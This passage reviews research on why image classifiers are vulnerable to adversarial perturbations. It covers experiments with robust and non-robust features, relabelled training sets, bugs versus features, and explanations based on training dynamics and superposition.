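| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the images was enough to produce some robustness, even with ordinary training. The control rules out the possibility that the procedure itself makes networks robust. The control images tended to look like the randomly chosen photographs they started from, so most of them would have seemed mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on them still labelled 87.68% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

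However, the new network was much less robust than the network used to filter its training images. When *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment with L-infinity budgets, the network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network kept 83.2% and 61.6%. The researchers then used the new network as a filter to make another set of images, which looked like their random starting photographs, much as images filtered through an ordinary network do. The researchers concluded that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, which the robustified images still contained.

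### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues used the robustified set to see what happens when non-robust features are scarce. They also tried the reverse and built training sets in which only non-robust features predicted the correct label.

They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a new label for it, such as "frog". They then perturbed the photograph over 100 gradient steps so that an ordinary network would give it the new label, keeping the change within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They added the altered photograph to the new training set under that label, although a person would still see a dog.

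They chose the new labels in two ways. In the random set, each photograph received a label drawn at random from all the classes. In the deterministic set, each class received the label of the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog was labeled "horse". They then trained new networks from scratch on each set and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

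The table below gives the test accuracy and the results of a CIFAR-10 replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with its classes merged into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The perturbations to its images had an L2 budget of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, replication | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
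| Original photographs | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random set | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic set | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The replication nearly matched the original result for the random set. Its result for the deterministic set was ten points below the original, but still more than three times the accuracy of guessing. The original networks also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of newly collected photographs, so their success was not limited to one set of test images.

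The Restricted ImageNet percentages are less impressive than they look, because the groups are very unequal in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the subset, so a network that always predicted "dog" could score about 58%. The network trained on the deterministic set probably had not learned to do this, since its pictures of dogs all carried another label, but CIFAR-10 still provides clearer evidence.

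### Why the deterministic set is the stronger test

One possible objection is that the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to comments on the paper, explains how this could happen in the random set. Suppose that a robust feature equals +1 for cats and –1 for dogs, and that a perturbation can move it by 0.1. When labels are random, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero among them. The perturbation then raises the feature by 0.1 in each of these images, which raises the average to 0.1. A network could learn from this small difference that positive values mean "cat", and would then recognise real cats by a robust feature.

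The same trick fails in the deterministic set. If every dog carries the label "cat", the feature starts at −1 among images labelled "cat", and the perturbation can only raise it to −0.9. A network that learned from this feature would associate negative values with "cat" and would label every real dog in the test set a "cat".

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute. He took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier and proved that they were robust within an L2 distance of 0.25. He then trained a classifier on each relabelled set using only these features. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier trained on the random set reached 23.5% accuracy, well above chance. The classifier trained on the deterministic set reached 6.81%, below chance, as expected if the robust features in that set are misleading.

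Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the accuracy on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. His features reproduce about a quarter of the accuracy above the 10% expected by chance. He calls his result a weak lower bound, because a deep network might extract more from the robust features than a linear classifier can. However, his proof covers perturbations only half as large as those used to build the sets, so some of the features he counts as robust might not be robust to the full-size ones.

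Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control that supports the same conclusion. They rebuilt the relabelled sets with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which should depend much less on non-robust features. A network trained on the new random set still reached 25.2% accuracy, which suggests that some leakage happens. One trained on the new deterministic set reached only 5.8%. When they tested that second network against the shifted labels instead of the correct ones, it scored 65.5%, so it had mostly learned to match visible features to the shifted labels, for example by labelling dogs as "frogs".

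The network trained on the original deterministic set did the opposite, giving 43.7% of the test photographs their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted label. Both the visible features and the perturbations had predicted the labels during training, but the network relied more on the perturbations. Networks may not rely more on non-robust features when they learn from natural photographs. The perturbations were optimised to make the first network confident of the new label, which may have made the non-robust features much stronger than they normally are.

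### From the experiment to the claim about networks

The experiment indirectly supports the claim that networks rely on non-robust features. The new network labelled 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and because it started from scratch, it can only have learned to do this from the relabelled images. The visible features of those images were paired with the wrong labels, so they could not have helped. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the label in unaltered photographs. These patterns are useful because they predict the label, and non-robust because perturbations within a small budget were enough to change them.

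The network on which Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations likely relies on these patterns. It must respond to them, since changing them changed its answers, and because they also predict the correct label in ordinary photographs, responding to them should help it answer correctly. But the experiment does not measure what share of this network's correct answers depends on non-robust features. The 43.7% is the accuracy of a new network trained on the altered images.

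The premise about visible features was the most doubtful of these. Goh's test gives good reason to doubt it for the random set but not for the deterministic set, so the argument should rest on the deterministic set.

Another possible objection is that the perturbations carried a coded copy of the first network, which the new network decoded. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with different designs could also learn from the relabelled images, and these networks could not simply have copied the first network's weights. They could have copied its features, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that their hypothesis predicts this. The new network could have passed the test only if the copied features also predicted the labels of ordinary photographs.

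The experiment also helps with a weakness in the definition. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For example, suppose one robust number is +1 for cats and –1 for dogs, and another is +1 or –1 at random but moves by 2 under a tiny perturbation. Their sum, divided by √2, has a usefulness of about 0.71, which an attacker can reduce to –0.71. All of the sum's predictive value comes from the first number and all of its fragility from the second, so neither number is both predictive and fragile.

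Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition permits such mixtures, but argue that mixtures cannot explain the results. If the features were mixtures, a perturbation in the deterministic set would reverse only the useless part, and the robust part would still indicate the wrong label. A network trained on that set would then fail on ordinary photographs. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases, and finds this surprising because nobody has yet written a short definition that does the same.

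Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) later trained networks only on non-robust features in five medical image classification tasks, and all of them did well above chance. However, in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau and colleagues (2024) found that the account of non-robust features does not fully apply to small networks that learn what normal examples look like and then flag anything unusual. These networks also learned fragile features, such as texture, but the features did not always help with the task.

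### Why perturbations transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature in one network will also reverse it in the others. This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, since the same patterns could predict the label in both halves.

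Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this. If some network designs are better at picking up the features used by a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, then perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 should fool ordinary networks of those designs more often. They built a deterministic set by perturbing photographs against a ResNet-50 and trained networks of five designs on it. The better a design did on ordinary photographs after training on the relabelled set, the more often perturbations transferred to ordinary networks of that design. The pattern also held when they counted only cases where the network being fooled gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

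The comparison covers only five designs and shows only a correlation. Designs that resemble ResNet-50 might, for instance, share its blind spots as well as its features. Perturbations that do not transfer provide better evidence. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others, and found that a new network could not learn to classify ordinary photographs from them. Engstrom and colleagues added this result to their comparison and report that it fits the same trend. These perturbations are adversarial bugs, so shared features can explain why many adversarial examples transfer but not why every adversarial example exists.

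### A model with two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case simple enough to solve mathematically. Each class is a cloud of points with a normal distribution. The clouds have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix Σ, and their centres are at μ and –μ. The most accurate classifier answers with the sign of

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

If the coordinates vary independently, this means multiplying each coordinate by its mean, dividing by its variance and adding up the results. A coordinate that varies little gets a large weight, because even a small difference in it is informative.

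This classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, or Mahalanobis distance. The attacker's budget is in L2 distance, where a change of 0.1 counts the same in every coordinate. Ilyas and colleagues show that the vulnerability in this model comes from the mismatch between the two measures.

Suppose a coarse coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fine coordinate has a mean of ±0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The coarse one alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time and the fine one 99.87%. The classifier's weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.06/0.0004 = 150, so a point at the centre of the positive class scores 4 × 1 + 150 × 0.06 = 13. Lowering the coarse coordinate by 0.12 reduces the score by only 0.48. Lowering the fine coordinate by the same amount reduces it by 18, which gives −5 and the wrong label. The L2 distance is 0.12 in both cases,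 but that is about a quarter of a standard deviation in the coarse coordinate and six in the fine one.

Their first theorem calculates how much loss an attacker can add. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty, C, that makes larger perturbations more costly for the attacker. In d dimensions, the added loss is

tr[(I + (C·Σ – I)⁻¹)²] – d

where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. If the total variance is fixed, the added loss is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor. With C = 10 and two coordinates that each have a variance of 1, for example, the formula gives 0.47. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2 instead, the total is the same but the added loss is 3.12.

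The second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this model. The classifier still learns the correct centres, but it replaces the true covariance with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ²)

The number λ depends on the budget. With no attacker, λ is infinite and Σ_r is simply Σ. As the budget grows from zero, λ becomes smaller and the identity matrix matters more, so the classifier acts as if every coordinate were noisier than it is. (The proof covers small budgets and uses a slightly simplified attacker, an approximation that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.)

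In the example with a coarse and a fine coordinate, setting λ to 100 raises the variance used for the coarse coordinate only from 0.25 to about 0.27, but raises the variance used for the fine coordinate roughly thirtyfold, from 0.0004 to about 0.012. The weight on the fine coordinate therefore drops from 150 to about 5, while the weight on the coarse one stays near 4. Accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 99.98% to 98.4% because the classifier now relies much less on the fine coordinate, which is informative. Accuracy under the worst perturbation of size 0.12 rises from about 8% to 96%.

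A third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible centres, adversarial training brings the gradient of the classifier's score closer in direction to the straight line between the two classes. In the same example, the angle between them shrinks from about 85 degrees to about 50. Other researchers had noticed that the gradients of robust image networks look more meaningful to people, and the theorem suggests one reason why.

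The model does not prove that photographs behave this way, because it has only two classes with identical, very simple shapes, unlike real images. It also does not show that robustness must always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give another example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a different one that is accurate but fragile. There, adversarial training removes the fragility without reducing accuracy.

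### Training networks towards non-robust features

A developer can make a network learn non-robust features by changing the training objective, as well as by relabelling the data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, changed the objective to protect the privacy of people whose photographs are used to train face classifiers. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a classifier adjusts an artificial face until the classifier identifies it as a particular person. The result can look like the real person. Torp and colleagues reasoned that this attack would be harder if the classifier depended on patterns that carry no visible likeness.

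Their method, called Anti Adversarial Training, minimises

E[ ℓ(h_θ(x), y) + λ · min over δ of ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y′) ]

where y′ is the name of a different person, chosen at random, and λ here sets how much the second part counts. At each step, the training program perturbs a photograph of one person so that the current network gives it the other person's name. It then adjusts the network to give the original photograph its correct name and the perturbed photograph the other name. Adversarial training would attach the correct name to both. The method resembles training on the random set of Ilyas and colleagues, except that the program keeps recalculating the perturbations as the network changes.

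Torp and colleagues trained ten networks on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, and chose at random which five would use the extra term. They measured the attack's success by running a separate classifier on the reconstructed faces. The classifier identified the right person in 84% of cases for the networks without the extra term and in 6.5% for those with it.

Because they assigned the networks at random, the extra term almost certainly caused the drop. The explanation that it did so by shifting the networks towards non-robust features is a further inference, but other evidence supports it. Torp and colleagues found that three earlier privacy defences had also made networks more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and that the defences that protected privacy best reduced robustness the most. One of them, TL-DMI, protects privacy by training fewer of a network's parameters on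 the private photographs. A face classifier trained this way was 91.1% accurate on ordinary photographs and 0% accurate under adversarial perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step.

A privacy attack, like an adversarial attack, can fail because it is badly chosen, so Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) repeated the test with stronger attacks in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. The success rate on FaceScrub rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against NegLS, a defence that interferes with the attacker's gradients, but stayed at 5.8% against Anti Adversarial Training. They also scored the reconstructions with a second, adversarially trained classifier, in case the usual one failed to detect visible likenesses. Rescoring the same images raised the standard attack's measured success rate from 43.0% to 90.1% for an adversarially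 trained face classifier, but lowered it slightly, from 5.8% to 4.2%, for Anti Adversarial Training.

The network trained with Anti Adversarial Training was 94.1% accurate on ordinary FaceScrub photographs, compared with 94.3% for an undefended one. Smith and colleagues still describe the method as a tool for studying cause and effect, not a practical defence, because it deliberately sacrifices adversarial robustness. Torp and colleagues kept the ordinary loss in the formula because, they say, a network could not reach competitive accuracy on this task with non-robust features alone.

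## Whether the fault lies in the data, the network or the training method

The relabelling experiments show that ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and that networks can learn them. The experiments do not show how many adversarial examples depend on these patterns, or why a network learns them when a photograph of an animal also shows ears and a tail. Researchers have since attributed adversarial examples to accidents in the weights of individual networks, to the training method, and to the way a network stores more features than it has dimensions. More than one of these explanations can be true, so much of the dispute is about how much each explains.

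### Perturbations that teach nothing about the data

Nakkiran built his adversarial bugs by adding a condition to the ordinary attack: other networks, trained in the same way, should still give the altered photograph its original label. His perturbations make the following sum small:

ℓ(h₀(x + δ), y′) + ℓ(h̄(x + δ), y)

Here h₀ is the network under attack, h̄ is the average output of the other networks, y′ is the attacker's label and y is the original one. A perturbation that satisfies both conditions can give the other networks little evidence for y′. The search found such perturbations, so not every adversarial example depends on features that all these networks share.

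*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeats the experiment on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on photographs with these special perturbations reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test photographs for the random set and 7.8% for the deterministic set, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained with ordinary perturbations. Guessing gives 10%, so the networks learned essentially nothing about real photographs from the special perturbations.

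The researchers also checked how stable the perturbations were. During training, the network had seen randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured versions of each photograph, so the features it learned should survive such changes. They applied the same random changes to adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those built to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. Adversarial bugs apparently occupy such small regions of input space that a slight change to the image usually moves it outside them.

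This proves that bugs exist but not that they are common. Nakkiran used a special objective to find them, and an attacker who uses the ordinary one might rarely find any. To learn how common they are, researchers need a way to tell which ordinary adversarial examples are bugs.

### Measuring how far an attack changes data features

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a way to measure whether a perturbation alters a predictive feature or exploits a bug. It uses four more networks with the same design and training data as the network under attack but different random starting weights. The researchers assume that all five networks learn roughly the same predictive features but have different bugs. A perturbation that changes the average output of the other four has therefore probably altered a shared feature, while one that barely changes it probably exploits a bug in the attacked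 network.

The measure is

JS_Δ = JS(h̄(x), h̄(x + δ)) / average JS between ordinary photographs of the two classes

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. It is zero if they are identical. The division is needed because confident networks produce larger distances. A score of 1 means that the four networks treat the original and the altered photograph as differently as they would treat, for example, an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog.

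Suppose there are only two classes, and the four networks on average assign a 95% probability of "cat" to an ordinary cat photograph and 5% to an ordinary dog photograph. An altered cat photograph scores about 0.10 if that probability is 90%, and about 0.54 if it is 50%. A score below 0.10 therefore means that the perturbation barely changed the other networks' predictions.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for the same design trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

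| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

These are shares of successful attacks only, and most attacks at 1/255 failed. The standard network was 94.1% accurate on ordinary photographs, so the attack at 1/255 fooled it on about 28% of them, and bugs account for roughly 18% of all photographs. The same calculation gives about 36% at 3/255 and 14% at 5/255. The number of bugs therefore rises at first, although their share of successful attacks falls.

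A larger budget does not remove a bug, because an attacker who may change brightness by eight steps can still make the one-step change that fools the network. The falling share describes what the gradient search finds when larger changes are allowed. The researchers suggest that the search tends to find predictive features because these have the most influence on the loss during training.

The answer to "bugs or features" therefore depends on the attack budget. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, nearly all successful attacks on this network changed features that the other networks share, which supports Ilyas and colleagues. At 1/255, most successful attacks did not change shared features. For an adversarially trained network, the shift happens at a larger budget, with 36.6% of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

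The SAM results are good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. SAM reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 by more than half. The researchers used the other four networks to find the smallest perturbation that both changed shared features and fooled the network under attack. Its average L2 norm was 0.38 for both the standard and the SAM network, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. SAM thus removed many bugs but left the features as fragile as before. The researchers still expect many adversarial examples to be mixtures of bugs and features, and they found it hard to construct a bug that contained no predictive feature.

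The measure's main weakness is its assumption that different networks share features of the data but not quirks. If only one of the five networks had found a predictive pattern, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. A quirk common to all ResNet-50s would count as a data feature even if it predicted nothing. Comparing networks of different designs would help with this second problem. The experiment with relabelled photographs shows that networks also learn little about the data from perturbations that don't transfer, but it tests whole training sets, so it cannot confirm the score of a single image.

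### Whether other training methods find the same features

The networks in these experiments all learned from labelled photographs, a method called supervised learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that this method makes the test of a feature's usefulness too easy. If someone stamps a meaningless mark on every training photograph of a frog, a network can learn to recognise frogs by the mark. The mark is useful for classifying that collection, but it has nothing to do with frogs. The paper therefore counts a feature as truly useful only if networks can learn from it under several training methods.

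It compares supervised learning with three methods that do not use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar internal values for two altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. After training each network, the researchers fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal values and measured the accuracy. They then calculated

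relative usefulness = accuracy after training on images with one kind of feature / accuracy after training on ordinary images

A feature's cross-paradigm relative usefulness is its lowest score under any of the four methods. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the reported figures are 0.672 and 0.134. However, the reported score for non-robust features under contrastive learning on Tiny-ImageNet is 0.074. This is below the supposed minimum of 0.134, so one of those two figures must be wrong, but the score for robust features is much higher than either.

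Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between supervised networks of three different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both had the same design. This is a problem for any explanation of transfer based only on the photographs, because all the networks had learned from the same ones.

However, the stricter test measures something different from what Ilyas and colleagues defined, because their definition does not depend on the training method. A pattern that predicts "frog" in unaltered photographs does so whether or not a diffusion model learns it. The comparison with a stamped mark also fails, because a network that relied on the mark would do badly on ordinary test photographs, which lack it. The networks trained on relabelled images did well above chance on those photographs.

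Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers made the images, which could make the test harder for non-robust features. An image with a frog's non-robust features is labelled "frog" but still looks like the photograph it started from, perhaps one of a dog. A method that does not use labels can lower its loss mainly by representing the dog, which does not help predict "frog". In an image built from robust features, the visible object matches the label.

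The researchers partly answer this objection in an appendix to the paper. They built images from random noise, so no visible object would compete with the non-robust features, and took the features from networks trained without labels. The features still transferred poorly between methods. Those from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under contrastive learning, but only 18.7% under supervised learning, 10.1% under masked image modelling and 13.7% with a diffusion model. The result also shows that non-robust features are not unique to supervised learning, since contrastive learning produces them too.

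The stricter test is a reasonable way to judge how general a feature is, because a pattern that only one training method picks up is less likely to be part of what makes a frog a frog. But the title's claim that such features are not "real" is too strong, since they are present in ordinary photographs and improve a supervised network's accuracy. The paper's other description, "paradigm-wise shortcuts", fits the evidence better.

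The paper also questions whether robust features make a network robust. Networks trained on robustified images without labels had almost no resistance to attack. With contrastive learning, for example, accuracy was 0.23% at a budget of 4/255. The researchers concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* responds with its own measure. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on a supervised network trained on robustified images scored below 0.10. Bugs therefore do not explain that network's lost robustness, which the paper attributes to the return of non-robust features.

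If this reply is right, the training method still matters a lot, because a network can extract fragile features from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. Small changes to training can also affect robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, supervised networks trained on one robustified dataset were 8.2% accurate under L2 attack when the training images were left unchanged, and 20.8% accurate when the images were randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured.

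### Why standard training settles on fragile features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) explains mathematically why networks learn non-robust features first. In its model, an image consists of patches. A few contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and many more contain a weak, non-robust one about as large as the background noise. In a photograph of a cat, the ears might fill a few patches while a faint texture runs through most of the others.

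Li and Li show that a network can fit such data almost perfectly using either robust or non-robust features. A network that uses only the robust features resists nearly all attacks within the budget, while nearly all succeed against one that uses only the non-robust features. The loss is close to zero in both cases, so which network a developer gets depends on which features the training procedure strengthens first.

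Early in training, the network's response to a feature grows at a rate that depends on the cube of the feature's strength, added up over all the patches that contain it. (The cube comes from the function that Li and Li use inside the network.) In their simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2, and 15 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The totals are

robust: 1 × 2³ = 8

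non-robust: 15 × 1³ = 15

The response to the non-robust feature therefore grows faster. Its growth also speeds up as it gets stronger, so a small lead becomes a large one. Once this response is enough to classify the training images, the loss is nearly zero and training hardly changes the network, so the robust feature remains mostly unlearned.

Adversarial training interrupts this process. The attacker in the simulation has a budget of 1.2, which is enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 but only reduces a feature of strength 2 to 0.8. At first the network learns mainly the non-robust feature, and its accuracy under attack is zero. After about 150 of the 1,000 rounds of training, the attacks cancel the non-robust feature so thoroughly that the network's response to it stops growing. Its response to the robust feature keeps growing, and its accuracy under attack rises.

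The conclusion depends on the assumption that non-robust features are dense enough. If the robust feature had a strength of 3, its total would be 27, and by the same rule the network would learn it first. Li and Li base the assumption on what photographs look like, but they do not measure the strengths and densities in real images. They found the predicted pattern on three real image datasets, including CIFAR-10: standard training led mainly to non-robust features and adversarial training to robust ones. However, they had used a standard network to extract the non-robust features and an adversarially trained one to extract the robust features, so we would expect some agreement. Their proof also covers only a two-layer network and a one-step attack.

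If the theory is right, the fault lies in the combination of data and training method. The data contain both robust and non-robust features, and standard training favours the non-robust ones.

### Fragile parts of visible features

These accounts treat robust and non-robust features as separate, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that they are often entangled. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, is a small pattern that a perturbation can easily change, but it is also part of a visible nose.

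To test for entanglement, the researchers trained networks on relabelled photographs and tested them on images filtered through a robust network, which were supposed to contain only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were independent, what the networks had learned would be useless on these images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels scored 21.4% to 23.4%, depending on how robust the filter was, compared with 10% for guessing.

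To rule out leaked traces of robust features, the researchers repeated the test with deterministic labels, which should make any such traces lower the score. The scores were 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%. The effect on CIFAR-10 is small but in the direction that entanglement predicts.

The weak point is the test images, because the filter leaves some non-robust features in them. If some of these were artifacts of the dataset, they could also have raised the scores. But entanglement would explain why the filter leaves them in. If a robust feature is made up of many fragile parts, copying it into an image copies the parts too.

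The study also found that networks share mildly robust features. An ordinary network correctly labelled 58.3% of test images filtered through another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those filtered through a slightly robust one, trained with an L2 budget of 1/16. Perturbations computed on slightly robust networks also transferred better to ordinary networks. Some of the features that make attacks transfer may therefore be closer to what people see than the perturbations appear to be.

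### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Such a feature still assigns a number to every image, which measures how strongly the image's internal values point in that direction. A network can use more directions than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a change in one feature also affects the measurement of others.

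Suppose a network has two internal values and represents three features with these directions:

cat = (1, 0)

dog = (0, 1)

foliage = (–0.6, 0.8)

To represent an image, the network multiplies each feature's direction by the amount of that feature in the image and adds the results. To measure a feature, it multiplies each internal value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. The label is the feature with the highest measurement. If an image contains only foliage, in an amount of 1, the measurements are –0.6 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 1 for foliage, so the label is correct. Images with only a cat or only a dog also get the correct label.

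An image with 0.6 of cat and 0.5 of dog produces the internal values (0.6, 0.5), and the network labels it "cat". Adding 0.1 of foliage changes the values to (0.54, 0.58), and the network labels the image "dog", although the amounts of cat and dog have not changed. If the network had a third internal value, it could represent foliage at right angles to both animals, and adding foliage would then not affect the measurement of either one.

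Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculate the most efficient perturbation for a linear network of this type. The perturbation changes each feature in proportion to how well that feature's direction lines up with the difference between the two class directions. In the example, the difference between dog and cat is (–1, 1), so the perturbation changes cat by –1, dog by +1 and foliage by +1.4, all multiplied by the same small number. The largest change is to foliage, which has nothing to do with either animal, and this could be one reason why adversarial perturbations look meaningless.

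With only three features, the attack works because the image's scores were almost tied. A larger network has many more features that can contribute. If each of 400 unrelated features shifts the balance towards dog by 0.1 per unit, adding 0.02 of each shifts it by 0.8 in total. Ordinary photographs rarely contain so many unrelated features at once, so standard training does little to prevent the problem.

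### Superposition in toy models

Researchers can test this explanation most directly in toy models, small artificial networks whose features they choose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The paper's conclusions about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice were tentative.

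Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial examples and whether the reverse holds. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 internal values and then try to reconstruct the original 100. Such a network stores more features when each one occurs less often, so the researchers varied superposition by changing how often features occurred. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dropped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller.

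Adversarial training made the same kind of network store fewer features per dimension and cut the interference between features by about half. These networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which the correct label can be recalculated after any perturbation. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many internal values as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. A perturbation could change the network's answer only by changing the correct answer too. Attacks did succeed when the network had fewer internal values than classes.

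They also found that gradient attacks closely matched the perturbation they had calculated, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This match is weaker evidence than the failure of all 1,000 attacks, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between the two class scores points in exactly the direction of the calculated perturbation, with or without superposition. The task contains none of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, so the experiment shows only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability.

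The same experiments suggest another reason attacks transfer between networks. When the input features occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. In this account the data still matter because they determine which features overlap.

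This complicates the measure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. If five networks have the same overlaps, an attack on those overlaps will affect all five and get a high score. A high score therefore shows that the networks share a weakness, which could be either a predictive pattern or a similar arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but do not test, that interference could also explain how networks learn from relabelled photographs, because the perturbations combine features that are useful elsewhere.

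### Superposition in image networks

Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in an image network, so they could only test whether robustness affects it. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, either without adversarial training or with it at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. To estimate superposition, they used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network trained to reconstruct the internal values from a small number of directions. Its reconstruction errors were smaller on the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

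They write that they cannot think of any other change that would produce this result. But even if robust networks do have less superposition, superposition need not have caused the vulnerability. Adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, so a robust network may have fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features each image activated. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary photographs. They expected an increase if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. However, images altered by a one-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many. The comparison did not include images with random noise, so it can't show whether any unusual image activates extra features.

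Stevinson and colleagues encouraged superposition in vision transformers, a common type of image network, by adding a narrow layer just before the output. They varied the layer's width and used the overlaps between the class directions to predict which other classes an attack would make more or less likely. For example, an attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

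On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two internal values and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 internal values and 0.34 with 100. Few people would use the network with the strongest correlation, because it was only 58.7% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 89.3% for the network with ten internal values. The correlation also describes the pattern of side effects in successful attacks, not how easily attacks succeed.

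Increasing weight decay, a common penalty that keeps a network's weights small, can produce the same effect as a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues did this in networks without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions that the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks with many classes may be under similar pressure even without strong weight decay. ResNet-18, for example, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 internal values.

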